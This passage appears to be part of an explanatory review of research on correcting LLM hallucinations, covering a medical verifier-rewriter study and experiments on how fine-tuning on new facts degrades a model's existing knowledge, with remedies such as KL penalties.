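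A critique that includes the right year points clearly to a clean correction, but attempts at correction can still end in other ways. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) studied a system that checks and rewrites its answers before showing them to users. Of 59 real hallucinations, 38 were cleanly corrected and 8 were reduced to narrower claims. Six remained unresolved, and correction caused new harm in four. The other three persisted despite attempts to correct them or had mixed results.

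The system also damaged true statements. In 15 cases, the verifier rejected a correct claim and the rewriter replaced it with an error. In 11 others, the guidelines the verifier searched didn't support a medically defensible claim, so the rewriter weakened the claim until the verifier accepted it. The system doesn't train on its rewrites, but training a model to imitate them would reinforce the new errors along with the corrections.

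### Facts the model doesn't know

A correction can supply a fact that the model has never learned, but teaching many such facts can make the model less accurate on other questions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question many times with different example prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then trained the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

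The model learned unknown facts much more slowly. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. The researchers summarised the relationship as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where accuracy is in per cent, k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and u is the same for unknown facts. Learning an unknown example did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. When the researchers trained only on unknown facts until the model had learned them all, it answered just 55.8% of the test questions that it had previously got right every time. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of the damage.

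A common explanation is that when training repeatedly rewards a model for stating facts it doesn't know, the model may learn to guess confidently. This fits the experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, in which models trained towards facts from documents went on to make more false claims.

Later work points to a different main cause, at least for short questions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) first reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones. They then taught the model what country each of a set of invented places was in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. After a million new facts, accuracy on real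 places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the identifiers.

If the model had simply learned to guess, both kinds of name should have done similar damage. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. Training the model to say that Bergadena is in Greece makes it more likely to place Milan there too. By the same reasoning, correcting Teixeira's citizenship date could introduce errors about other fighters.

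However, these results cover only errors on questions the model could answer before training. Guessing would show up most clearly on questions it could never answer, so the results don't rule out guessing as a cause of invented details in long answers.

The paper also uses the name self-distillation for a KL penalty on moving away from the predictions of an earlier version of the model, but this teacher doesn't read any critique. The penalty cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. A penalty on changes to the model's weights didn't achieve this. Updating only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned only 1% of the new ones, so that method is unsuitable for teaching corrections.

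Mixing old facts into the training data is a less complete remedy. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that training a model on new people quickly damaged its knowledge of people it had learned about earlier, and that repeating the old facts only partly prevented this. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers also become more likely in irrelevant contexts.

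These experiments trained models on short answers supplied by other people or databases. A revised biography is mostly the model's own text, with perhaps one unfamiliar year, so the damage may be smaller. Developers can also check whether the model ever gives the right year without help. If it sometimes does, the correction reinforces an answer the model can already produce. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, training on facts the model got right only some of the time led to higher overall accuracy than training only on facts it always got right (43.6% compared with 40.5%).

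If the model never gives the right year, teaching it to leave the date out may be safer than teaching it the date. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared removing doubtful claims from training answers using external documents with removing them using the model's own internal estimate of whether each claim was true. Using the model's estimate left more unsupported claims in the training data, but the resulting model wrote more accurate answers.
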